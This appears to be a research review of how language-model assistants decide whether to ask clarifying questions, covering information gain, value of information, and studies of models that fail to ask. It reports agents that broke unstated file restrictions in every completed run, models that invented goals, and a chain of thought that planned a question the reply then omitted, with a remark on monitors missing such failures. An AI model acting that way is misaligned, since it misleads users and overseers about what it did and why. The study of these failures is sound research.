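# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning works out what to ask a user: listing goals, estimating the value of a question, and deciding to ask

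## What an assistant must work out before it asks

A request to an AI assistant is underspecified when it leaves open something the assistant needs to know to fulfil it. For example, a user who says "Send the report to Sam" may know two people called Sam, and the report may exist as both a PDF and a set of slides. The assistant can guess, or it can ask a clarifying question first. If it guesses wrong, the user may have to fix the mistake, and some mistakes, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, can't be fixed. But questions take the user's time, and an assistant that asks about everything saves the user no work.

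Most current assistants run on large language models, many of which write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Jason Wei and colleagues popularized the term in 2022, when they showed that models did better on hard problems if the prompt contained examples of worked reasoning. Reasoning models don't need such a prompt because their developers have trained them to write a long chain of thought before answering. The level of reasoning effort is often adjustable. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini at five levels, from none to "xhigh". A model with that much room to reason might use some of it to consider what it doesn't know about the user, but testing whether models do this requires an exact account of what there is to work out.

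The work has six steps. The assistant must first notice that the request leaves something open. It must then list hypotheses about what the user might want and weigh them, since some are far more likely than others. Next, it must choose the question whose answers would help most and decide whether to ask it or act without asking. If it asks, it must update its hypotheses based on the answer, then decide again whether to ask or act.

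If an assistant makes a mistake at an early step, the later steps inherit it. An assistant that never thinks of the second Sam gives that reading no probability, and no later calculation can correct this. The mathematics below offers little help, because it starts from a list that somebody has already made. Much of it comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which describes the first step of any decision analysis as purely intuitive. The decision maker picks out the courses of action that seem worth considering, and only then uses formal methods where they are likely to be useful.

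The usual formal setting for the problem is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced under the name in its title. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possibilities. It needs no separate incentive to learn, because learning what the human wants increases the shared reward whenever it leads to better action. The human benefits from teaching the robot for the same reason. In the paper's coffee-making example, the human shows the robot where the spare supplies are, and the robot asks what the button with the steam symbol is for. The paper also proves that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about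 the reward. For an assistant, this means that in the ideal case the conversation so far matters only through its effect on that belief. The ideal case requires the human and robot to agree on their strategies in advance, which is a strong assumption, but the framework carries over to dialogue, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have built a conversational version.

### Belief, entropy and information gain

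An assistant's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hypotheses at a given moment. Suppose that, based on the user's past messages, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 to Sam Lee being the intended recipient and 0.2 to Sam Ortiz. The PDF and the slides are equally likely, whoever the recipient is. Of the four hypotheses, Lee with the PDF and Lee with the slides therefore have a probability of 0.4 each, and Ortiz with the PDF and Ortiz with the slides have 0.1 each.

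Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a belief is. For a belief $b$ over hypotheses $h$,

$$H(b) = -\sum_h b(h)\,\log_2 b(h).$$

Entropy is 0 when the assistant is certain and 1 bit when two options are equally likely. The two possible formats for the report are equally likely, so the entropy of the format is 1 bit. One of the two possible recipients is more likely than the other, so the entropy of the recipient is lower, at 0.72 bits. The format and the recipient are independent, so their entropies add up to 1.72 bits for the whole belief.

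A question $q$ can have several answers $a$. Each answer would turn the belief $b$ into a new belief $b_a$ by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the chance that a user who wanted that thing would give that answer, and then rescales so that the total is 1. Expected information gain is the average fall in entropy:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_a p(a \mid q)\,H(b_a).$$

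The measure comes from statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's entropy to compare experiments by how much information each was expected to provide. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) credits him as the first to do this in a Bayesian setting. Asking a user a question is an experiment in this sense, with the wording as the design and the reply as the data. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017), in *Question Asking as Program Generation*, applied the measure to questions that people typed during a game like Battleship. They translated each question into a small program, ran it on the possible boards to get the answer for each, and calculated how much the answers would narrow down the possibilities.

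The word "average" in the definition matters because a particular answer can leave the assistant less certain than before. Suppose the assistant tries to identify the recipient by asking whether Sam will be at Monday's meeting. Ortiz attends every Monday and Lee attends one Monday in four. A "no" means the recipient is Lee. A "yes", which has a probability of 0.4, changes the probabilities from 0.8 for Lee and 0.2 for Ortiz to 0.5 each, and the entropy of the recipient rises from 0.72 bits to 1. Averaged over both answers, entropy still falls by 0.32 bits. If the probabilities are correct, the average reduction can never be negative.

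The same quantity also equals the entropy of the answer minus the entropy the answer would still have, on average, if one already knew what the user wanted. This form is often easier to compute. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, illustrate it with twenty questions, the game in which a player identifies a hidden item by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. The hidden item is a man born in the twentieth century, and the remaining candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. In their made-up numbers, the answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which only 0.17 would remain for someone who knew the man's identity, so the question gains 0.80 bits. The answer to whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 of that would remain even for someone who knew who he was, so the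 question gains only 0.01 bits. An assistant that looked only for questions whose answers it couldn't predict would rate the two about equally.

### The value of an answer

The formula for information gain doesn't account for what the assistant will do with the answer. Lindley intended this, because his measure was for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, Bernardo gave the measure a decision-theoretic justification in 1979. It treats reporting a belief as the decision and rewards the report for its accuracy on a logarithmic scale. That decision is very different from the one an assistant faces when it has a file to send.

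Value of information is the corresponding measure for someone who has to act. It is the average improvement in the outcome of the assistant's action that the answer would bring, before the cost of asking. Write $L(x,h)$ for the loss from action $x$ when hypothesis $h$ is true. Then

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q) = \min_x \mathbb{E}_{b}\,[L(x,h)] \;-\; \sum_a p(a \mid q)\,\min_x \mathbb{E}_{b_a}[L(x,h)].$$

Before it asks a question, an assistant must estimate two losses. The first is the expected loss of the best action it can take now. The second is the expected loss of the best action it can take after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The assistant should ask if the first loss exceeds the second by more than the loss from asking.

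Raiffa and Schlaifer worked this out for businesses deciding how much to spend on sampling, such as before accepting a batch of purchased parts. They called the quantity the "expected value of sample information" and the amount left after subtracting the cost of sampling the "expected net gain". In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard gave the question a lasting form by asking how much a construction company, about to bid for a contract without knowing its rivals' bids, should pay a clairvoyant to learn the lowest one. Usage still varies somewhat. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the whole expected reward after the answer. They then subtract the costs and compare the result with the reward of acting now, which leads to the same decision.

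Under this definition, an answer has value only if it could change the assistant's action, since otherwise the expected loss stays the same. The value is also never negative before subtracting the burden of asking, because the assistant can ignore a useless answer and act as it would have anyway. This assumes the assistant handles answers correctly. A language model that misreads a reply or gives it too much weight can choose a worse action than if it hadn't asked.

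The formula also needs losses and costs on a common scale, and putting them on one takes most of the judgement. A user's irritation and a misdirected file have no natural unit in common. For such cases, Raiffa and Schlaifer advised asking what the decision maker would pay to avoid the annoyance and entering that figure. This works well enough for a company with a budget, but an assistant has to infer the figure from what it knows about the user, so it can get the losses wrong too.

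### Which question to ask about Sam

Suppose a wrong recipient wastes 50 minutes of the user's time, a wrong format wastes 2, and each question takes 3. If both the recipient and the format are wrong, the losses add up. A message that asks about both counts as two questions.

If the assistant acts at once, its best choice is to send the report to Lee in either format. It has the wrong recipient with probability 0.2 and the wrong format with probability 0.5, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 2 = 11. (Sending to Ortiz would have an expected loss of 41.)

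Asking about the format removes one bit of uncertainty, but it only avoids the expected loss of 1 from a wrong format. The question is therefore worth 1, which is less than the penalty of 3 for asking it. Asking about the recipient removes less uncertainty, 0.72 bits, but is worth 10. The assistant would have acted the same way without asking if the answer is "Lee", but one time in five the user answers "Ortiz" and the assistant avoids a loss of 50.

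| What the assistant does | Bits gained | Expected loss from mistakes | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends at once | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Asks about the format | 1.00 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Asks about the recipient | 0.72 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Asks about both | 1.72 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

So the assistant should ask which Sam the user means, then send the report in either format. It still has an even chance of choosing the wrong format, but knowing the right one would add only 1 to the total, and asking would subtract 3. An assistant that picked its one question by information gain would ask about the format, and its total of 13 would be lower than that of an assistant that never asks.

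The expected loss of acting at once, 11, is also the most that any question or series of questions can be worth, because perfect knowledge of what the user wants would save only that much. Raiffa and Schlaifer used this bound to reduce the number of experiments they had to evaluate. Each question adds 3 to the loss, so four or more would add at least 12, and an assistant can reject any plan that is certain to ask that many without examining the questions.

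The result depends on the probabilities as well as the losses. If Lee were the recipient with probability 0.95, asking which Sam would reduce the expected loss by only 2.5, and the assistant should just send the file. The tipping point is 0.94. A model that states 0.95 when the right figure is 0.8 will make the wrong choice even if its arithmetic is correct. The choice therefore depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true.

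One advantage of information gain is that it can be calculated even when nobody knows the losses. Another is that it counts partial progress. For example, a "no" to the question about Monday's meeting confirms Lee, while a "yes" leaves an even split, so sending to Lee is still as good as sending to Ortiz. Neither answer gives the assistant a reason to change its action, so the question is worth 0 by the formula above, although it gains 0.32 bits. The formula uses one-step lookahead, which means it calculates a question's value as if the assistant would act right after the answer. But the assistant could follow a "yes" by asking for the surname. Under that plan, the first question adds 3 to the expected loss, the second adds 1.2 on average, and the format adds 1. The total of 5.2 is far better than the 11 from acting at once, but still worse than asking for the surname first.

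How much this matters depends on the task. In twenty questions, an early answer leaves many candidates and is useful almost entirely because it prepares for later questions, so information gain is a sensible score. The losses matter more when one or two questions would settle an everyday request. Rothe and colleagues, whose players only had to identify the board, noted that a more general setting would require a cost function to define how far an answer helps towards the goal. Information gain also ignores the effort of answering. When their model maximised information gain alone, it favoured questions such as the size of the red ship plus ten times the size of the blue one plus a hundred times the size of the purple one. The answer would reveal all three sizes, but no human player would want to work it out.

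### Conditioning and planning

A language model conditions on the text so far to assign probabilities to what comes next, then samples from them. If its training data contained many exchanges in which a careful colleague, told to send something to Sam, replied "Which Sam?", the model may well reply the same way. That is the right question, but the model could ask it without ever comparing it with the question about the format.

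Planning means making that comparison. For each question it might ask, a planner imagines each answer, works out what it would do next and how well that would turn out, and averages the results. Raiffa and Schlaifer made this distinction for statisticians, calling the two sides terminal and preposterior analysis. Terminal analysis finds the best act given the result that occurred, without considering results that could have occurred instead. Preposterior analysis chooses the experiment, which requires running a terminal analysis for every result that might occur and weighting each by its probability. In the Sam example, acting at once means comparing four actions under one belief. Scoring the two direct questions means repeating that comparison under four imagined beliefs, two for each question. The work grows with the number of questions and answers considered.

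Conditioning on the conversation so far does part of what an assistant must do before it asks a question. Earlier questions and answers in the prompt change the model's predictions, and Choudhury and colleagues treat this in-context updating as a way to revise beliefs with little computation, though they found it unreliable. The updating accounts for what the user has already said, but predicting how the user would answer a new question is a separate calculation.

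A model could in principle plan by conditioning, since conditioning is how it produces text and planning is something the computation can achieve. A chain of thought is also produced by conditioning, one word after another, yet it can contain a plan, such as "if the answer is Ortiz I would have sent it to the wrong person, whereas the format hardly matters". A network might also make some equivalent of this comparison internally without writing any of it down.

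A model that plans its questions and one that reproduces what colleagues generally ask will differ in unusual circumstances. Suppose Sam is about to walk on stage, and a report in the wrong format causes a loss of 40 instead of 2. The question about the format is now worth 20, twice as much as the question about the recipient, so a planner would ask it first. The model that reproduces common questions would still ask "Which Sam?" first. One good question in a familiar situation is therefore weak evidence of planning, and experimenters need to vary the losses or alter the reasoning to learn more.

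### Where the comparison can take place

When an assistant asks the right question, it may have made the comparison behind that question in its written reasoning. It would then have named both Sams in the chain of thought, estimated roughly how likely each is, considered what would go wrong in each case, and chosen the question for that reason. It would not need formulas, since "Probably Lee, but sending this to the wrong Sam would be serious, and either format will do" contains everything the decision requires.

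Code around the model may make the comparison instead, as in BED-LLM, the system of Choudhury and colleagues. The language model proposes hypotheses, and the program discards those that conflict with earlier answers and weights the rest equally. The model then suggests candidate questions and gives the probability of each possible answer under each hypothesis. The program uses these probabilities to calculate each question's information gain and sends the user the question with the highest score. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' program does much the same with value of information, which also lets it decide when to stop asking. If such a system asks good questions, that is evidence that the formula is useful and that the model can supply decent hypotheses, questions and probabilities, but not that the model would have made the comparison in its own reasoning.

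The remaining possibility is that the model makes no explicit comparison and asks out of learned habit. Developers can fine-tune a model on conversations in which a question led to a better final response. Training then weighs questions against outcomes across many users, and the model retains a tendency to ask certain things in certain situations. This can work well, and it takes little compute when the model is in use. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that such methods typically assume a question always burdens the user by the same amount, so there is no particular reason to expect the habit to adapt when a user is in a hurry or when a mistake would be unusually serious.

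These cases can look identical from the outside, and they can also mix. A model with a trained habit of asking which Sam the user means may write a sound comparison before the question, but it might have asked the same thing with the comparison deleted. The issue is faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the model's output. Reading the chain of thought is not enough to establish faithfulness, however sensible the reasoning looks.

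## Noticing that a request leaves something open

"Send the report to Sam" looks like a complete instruction. An assistant can find the gaps only by connecting it with facts outside the sentence, such as a second Sam in the contact list or a second version of the file. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that ambiguous wording is easier to spot than a missing fact, because the competing readings are in the text. When a fact is missing, nothing in the text signals the gap, and a model can fill in a likely value without saying so and answer with confidence.

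Whether models can notice that a request leaves something open depends on what counts as noticing. A model may classify a request as ambiguous when prompted to, mention the gap in its chain of thought unprompted, or act on the gap by asking the user or at least stating what it has assumed. Models score best on classification, but only acting on the gap helps the user.

### Judging a question and answering it

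*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared whether models judge a question ambiguous with how they answer it. The test used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions labelled for ambiguity, and 575 of the 1,000 were ambiguous. A typical one is "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models first answered the questions normally. In a separate run, the models received a definition of ambiguity and had to judge whether each question was ambiguous, then explain the verdict and list the possible interpretations.

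Nine of the ten models flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. When simply responding to questions, none asked for clarification in more than 4.9% of cases. GPT-4.1 flagged three quarters of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on about 0.3% of them.

The paper's title implies that the models knew and kept quiet. The results for clear questions make the "knowing" look a good deal weaker:

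| Model | Flagged ambiguous questions | Flagged clear questions | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

Qwen2.5-14B flagged ambiguous and clear questions at nearly the same rate, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet did better, flagging ambiguous questions about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. Some of the "clear" questions may be ambiguous despite their labels, but that can't fully explain why models flagged them, because GPT-4.1 also flagged 52% of AmbigQA's disambiguated versions. Claude Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but it asked them slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%)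 than about ambiguous ones.

Compared with human explanations, the models' explanations also attributed ambiguity too often to a shared name, as in "Who is Ben Stone?", and too rarely to unclear scope. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" has unclear scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

These are older models, and they answered without the long chain of thought of a reasoning model. (The main text calls the Claude models version 3.5, while an appendix lists version 4.5.) The classification prompt also asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not inform the verdict. A reasoning model could at least notice the gap before answering.

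### What reasoning models write when a premise is missing

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, gave models mathematics problems that were unsolvable as written. Most were school-level word problems from GSM8K with one number removed. In one, James runs three sprints three times a week and the model has to work out how many metres he runs in total, but the problem doesn't give the length of a sprint. A good reply points this out or asks for the length.

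The reasoning models mostly wrote two to four times as much for incomplete problems as for complete ones. DeepSeek R1, an open model from early 2025, averaged 3,246 tokens (words or parts of words) on the incomplete GSM8K problems and 1,226 on the complete ones. The extra text seldom helped. R1 identified which number was missing and then declined to answer or asked for it in only 16.5% of cases. GPT-4o, which writes no long chain of thought, did so in 46.9% of cases, using about 200 tokens. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 did best, at 55.7%.

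Most of the reasoning models detected the gap. Fan and colleagues split the chains of thought of four open models into steps and had GPT-4o check each step for doubt that the problem was solvable. Between 83% and 100% of the chains contained such doubt, and on average it first appeared within the first four steps. After that, the text tended to go in circles, repeatedly restating the question, guessing at what the user had meant, and trying out assumptions and then doubting them.

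R1 used words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" about 45 times per incomplete problem and 4 times per complete one. Reasoning models second-guess themselves on complete problems too, so expressions of doubt don't prove that a model has noticed something missing, but a general habit of hedging wouldn't produce that difference.

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five reasoning models would ask for missing information, using 1,311 incomplete problems, some without a premise and others without a goal. When the prompt contained only the problem, the models asked for information about 25% of the time. When it also told them to ask if they needed to, the rate rose to about 50%, but they still questioned at most 8% or so of the complete problems. At least 85% of their questions about incomplete problems addressed the actual gap. This is much better discrimination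 than Su and Cardie found, although a missing number in a word problem is also easier to identify than a second reading of a trivia question.

Two of the five models, R1 and Qwen3, expose their chains of thought, so the researchers could examine the cases where the model failed to ask. On problems with a missing premise, roughly three quarters of these chains contained an attempt to work around the gap, for instance by assuming a value. Only 19% to 28% mentioned the need to ask the user. That range may be somewhat low because the judging model read at most ten steps of the longer chains. Still, the models often treated the missing information as something to infer, even though the user could have supplied it.

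In one chain of thought, the model noted that answering without asking might give a wrong result, correctly concluded that it was best to request more details, and drafted the question. Its reply then left the question out and gave a final answer. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have expected the model to ask.

### Invented goals

When a problem lacked a goal and R1 and Qwen3 didn't ask about it, about 95% to 98% of their chains of thought made up a goal and pursued it. At most 5% mentioned the need to ask a question. The chains were about as long as those for complete problems, so they contained little of the repetitive reasoning that a missing premise caused.

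In one case, the entire input was a statement that the problem must be solved without a calculator. R1 wrote that the problem was about a triangle, made up the coordinates (1, 2), (4, 6) and (6, 3) for its corners, and correctly calculated its area as 17/2. In another case, the input defined a proper divisor and listed the proper divisors of 12 as an example. R1 began by saying it needed to find the proper divisors of an integer, and gave the list from the example as its final answer.

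A third input described a regular hexagon divided into six equilateral triangles, one of which has a perimeter of 21 inches. This time R1 noted that the original problem statement was missing, and went back to the part of the prompt that invited it to ask. Then it suggested that the task might be to find the hexagon's perimeter, and answered 42. This is a sensible guess, since a textbook could well have asked for that.

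A reader or a monitoring program could detect the failure in the hexagon chain, because the model expresses doubt and then guesses. In the divisor chain, the model treats the invented goal as the user's from the first sentence, and the rest of the reasoning is orderly and confident, so a monitor could catch the mistake only by comparing the chain with the request.

### Newer models

Tests from the second half of 2026 don't show the gap steadily narrowing. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between generations. It replayed the same recorded turns of a puzzle game to three OpenAI models. In the game, a human describes a piece and an AI system has to find it among 24 similar ones. When the models saw the board and pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7%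 and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. With text descriptions, GPT-5 again asked the most and GPT-4.1 the least. In the image version, GPT-5.5 had less need to ask than GPT-5 because it chose the right piece more often, but a third of its placements were still wrong.

The newer models did improve in one respect, cutting back more than GPT-4.1 on placing pieces as the instructions got vaguer. The researchers rewrote the instructions in stages, from a full description down to "Place the next piece." At each stage, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 placed a piece about 24 percentage points less often than at the stage before, while GPT-4.1's rate fell by only 9 points. When asked in a separate call how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the right one, the models also gave more uncertain answers as the instructions got vaguer.

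The models were much worse at noticing ambiguity when the researchers kept the instruction the same and added look-alike pieces. Errors rose about as steeply as they had with vague wording, but the models' stated uncertainty rose only about a fifth as much, and they mostly kept placing pieces as before. They often chose a look-alike with nearly as much confidence as they would have had in the right piece. Two Sams in a contact list create the same kind of problem, because the instruction would be clear if the list had only one.

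A user may not catch the mistake either. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded turns to people who could see the target pattern but not the AI system's board. Those who saw only the system's usual messages accepted 78% of the wrong placements and 79% of the correct ones.

Agents, which carry out longer tasks with software tools, also tend not to ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed the goal, the context or the constraints, or made them vague. It tested two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, along with GLM-5.3. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's context and carry out its tool calls. The agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of underspecified runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw.

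The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions and in 12.5% when the goal was missing. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as which files were off limits, the agents completed as many tasks as they did with full instructions, but every completed run broke the restriction. A model has very little to notice when a rule is missing. The researchers estimated that answering every request for clarification would have raised success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when a constraint was missing.

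In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that search the literature and write reports, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. They removed details that real users tend to leave out, such as the period or population of interest, and sorted the agents' responses by whether they asked, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing. All three most often showed no sign of noticing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption. Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than the others in three of four conditions, possibly because the agents noticed only the more serious gaps, but a stated assumption at least lets the user see where the report went wrong.

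There is less evidence on the Claude models of 2026. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases in which an instruction contained an ambiguous verb, and no model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 took "finalize" to mean save rather than send, which happened to be safe. In another case, it cleared a usage history without settling what the user meant by "clear each one up". Five cases are too few to estimate how often models point out an ambiguity, and none of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

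### Why models answer anyway

Su and Cardie argue that training teaches models to leave doubt out of their answers, because developers reward responses that human raters find helpful, and raters may prefer a direct answer. This is plausible, but Su and Cardie only compared finished models, so they have no evidence about the effect of the rewards.

Fan and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from the rule-based rewards developers use to train reasoning models, which favour correct final answers and do little to limit length. They also propose that it spreads when developers train one model on another's output. To test the second idea, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 50 responses that R1 had written to formulas with undefined variables. The tuned model wrote longer responses to word problems and declined fewer of the unsolvable ones. But R1 had declined only 6% of the formulas, so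 most of the training examples showed a model answering an unanswerable question, and the small model could have learned to do the same from them alone. The experiment also doesn't show how R1 picked up the habit. Research is also divided on a related problem, whether reinforcement learning makes models invent facts. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cite work in which reinforcement learning often made models invent more facts and other work in which a full training pipeline reduced the problem.

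The best evidence that training affects whether a model asks comes from Huang, Qin and colleagues, who fine-tuned copies of one base model on different sets of problems. A copy trained only on complete problems asked about fewer than 1% of the incomplete ones, even though the prompt invited questions. A copy trained only on incomplete problems asked about every problem, including the complete ones. The copies learned by imitating example answers, so the result doesn't show that training with rewards has the same effect.

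Test prompts explain another part of the gap. People who set a mathematics problem normally make sure it has a solution, so a model that fills in a missing number may be reasonably assuming a typing error. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, inviting the models to ask questions roughly doubled how often they did, which suggests that they had taken the bare problem as a demand for an answer. Even with the invitation, they asked only about half the time.

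Other material in the prompt can have a similar effect. When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages, GPT-4o flagged 62% of the ambiguous questions instead of 80%, and Claude Haiku asked for clarification on about half as many. The passages made the questions look answerable, although they contained only facts about the topic and nothing about what the user had meant. The classification prompt probably had the opposite effect. It listed several ways a question can be ambiguous, which may account for many of the false alarms. Part of the difference between "knowing" and "showing" therefore comes from the prompts, since one suggested that information was missing and the other that the question could be answered.

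AM-Bench also suggests that the harness a model runs in affects how often it asks. The same five models asked at least twice as often in NullClaw as in any of the other three harnesses, so training can't explain the difference. The study doesn't identify which feature of NullClaw was responsible.

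## Listing what the user might want

An assistant that has noticed a gap in a request still has to work out what might fill it. Suppose it sees that "Send the report to Sam" leaves the format open, but lists only two hypotheses, the PDF for Sam Lee and the slides for Sam Lee. Asking which Sam the user means seems worth nothing, because both hypotheses give the same answer. Asking about the format still isn't worthwhile, so the assistant sends the report without asking and estimates its expected loss at 1. The true expected loss is 11, because the user may have meant Sam Ortiz, and asking about the recipient would have cut it to 4.

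### What goes on the list

Some lists can come from outside the model. For example, a program can copy every Sam from the user's contacts, which puts Sam Ortiz on the list even if the model wouldn't have thought of him. This works for recipients, files, or products in stock. Most goals have no existing list to copy, so the model has to come up with the possibilities itself, and the list includes only the ones it writes down.

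The list can contain whole goals or their separate components. The Sam request has four possible whole goals, or two components (recipient and format) with two options each. With ten two-way choices, there would be 1,024 whole goals but only 20 options. However, listing components separately loses any connection between them, such as Lee usually getting PDFs and Ortiz usually getting slides.

A model can also list candidate solutions instead of goals. If a user asks for a function that sorts names, the model can write twenty versions, and the differences between them indicate what the request left open, such as whether capital letters matter. A program can run these candidates and compare their outputs, which it can't do with descriptions of goals. But some candidates differ only because the model made a mistake. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025)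 distinguishes ambiguity in the task from the model's uncertainty about the solution, since a model can be uncertain about a clear task because it is hard.

### Naming the kind of ambiguity first

Having a model name the kind of ambiguity before it writes a question can get it to consider more readings. Tang, Soulier and Guigue (2025), in *Clarifying Ambiguities*, call this AT-CoT, for "Ambiguity Type-Chain of Thought". Their prompt defines three types. A query is semantically ambiguous if a word or name could refer to several things. It may need specifying if it is too broad, or generalizing if the user wants something broader than they typed. For the search "mirror effect in small room", specifying leads to questions about where to place mirrors, and generalizing leads to a question about interior design tips. For the Sam request, the semantic type should lead the model to consider both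 Sams.

Tang and colleagues compared four prompts on a small model, Llama-3-8B. They scored each prompt by how close its best generated question came in meaning to any question that human annotators had written for the same query. On ClariQ, a set of web searches, the plain prompt scored 79.3 and free reasoning scored 80.0. Adding the definitions without reasoning scored 78.8, and reasoning about the types (AT-CoT) scored 82.0. The order was the same on two other datasets, so the definitions helped only when the model used them in a chain of thought. On the most ambiguous ClariQ queries, free reasoning scored slightly lower than no reasoning (78.0 against 78.5), while AT-CoT scored 82.4.

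The benefit to users was smaller. When a simulated user answered one question about a web search, the quality of the results rose from 0.123 without clarification to 0.232 with the plain prompt and 0.244 with AT-CoT, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the gain came from asking any sensible question. Scoring only the best match also means that a method can do well with one good question even if it misses every other interpretation of the query.

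A model may also name the wrong type of uncertainty. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, had models decide whether a difficulty came from missing documents, an ambiguous query or their own limited ability. The best of six models was right 55% of the time. Llama-3-70B labelled nearly every ambiguous query correctly, but only 39% of the queries it called ambiguous were. In one example, the user asks for the best yoga class in New York, but the supplied document covers London, so the model may ask whether the user means London. A model that labelled this query ambiguous would list possible meanings for a request that was already clear.

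### Sampling solutions and looking for what separates them

Kobalczyk and colleagues' method starts from solutions. In their version of twenty questions, the hidden item is an animal and the player gets ten questions. Before each question, the model:

1. lists 20 animals that fit the answers so far;
2. checks every animal against every earlier answer, discards those that don't fit and writes replacements;
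3. proposes five questions;
4. answers each question for each animal on the list;
5. asks the question that divides the list most evenly.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, this ranked the right animal higher among the model's guesses, and did so after fewer questions, than just prompting for a question. It also beat prompting for five questions and letting the model choose among them. The gap was much smaller with the stronger GPT-4o-mini. Neither model writes a long chain of thought by default, so the result doesn't show that a reasoning model would need the same method.

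The list could be useful without containing the hidden animal. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that the chosen questions ruled out more animals from a separate list of 500 than the model's unaided questions did. Twenty animals can represent the rest well enough to show whether "Is it a mammal?" is a good question. For the Sam request, the list has to include Ortiz, because no other entry can stand in for that one.

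The list has to be varied. The researchers measured variety by calculating how much information 330 fixed questions would provide, on average, about the animals on a list. Lists of ten scored 0.46 with an ordinary prompt and 0.57 when the prompt asked for a "diverse, and representative set". With the ordinary prompt, the list had to include 30 animals to reach 0.58, so asking for variety helped about as much as tripling the list's length.

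For programming tasks, the model proposed a test input, and a reference solution stood in for the user by giving the correct output. A program then ran each candidate and kept only those that gave the same output. On 48 tasks, with four questions each, choosing questions by how they divided the candidates led to more correct programs than letting the model ask unaided, though the gain was again smaller for stronger models. Running the candidates checked the list almost without error. In the animal game, the model had to check its own list, and as the answers accumulated it proposed more animals that didn't fit them.

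### Keeping a list through a conversation

Goals can also change while the user talks. In an example from *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a shopper asks for cake ingredients, then says it should be a vanilla cake for twelve, then rules out dairy. An ordinary assistance game assumes the user has one fixed goal from a known set. Ma and colleagues instead use a set of goals that can grow and shrink, which their system, GOOD, tracks with a language model.

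Each hypothesis in GOOD is a set of goals written in plain language. After every exchange, the model generates new or revised sets, including goals the user has only implied, and removes sets that no longer fit. It then ranks the rest, either by picking the most likely directly or by comparing them in pairs and counting wins. The component that chooses the next action receives the most likely sets.

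In grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it. That is a lenient standard because there were several versions to choose from, and language models did most of the judging. A separate, more informative test of the ranking step used 30 multiple-choice questions, with each answer option reworded four times to make 20 candidates. Comparing candidates in pairs put a correct one first every time, while direct prompting did so 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate ten candidates itself, with no guarantee that the right answer was among them, every ranking method fell to between 27% and 34%, below the 37% the model scored by answering directly.

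The lower scores may reflect right answers that were missing from the list or ranked too low. But pairwise comparison made no mistakes when the right answer was listed, so missing answers probably explain most of the fall in its score from 100% to 33%. The test is small and its questions aren't user requests, but it suggests that better lists would help more than better ranking.

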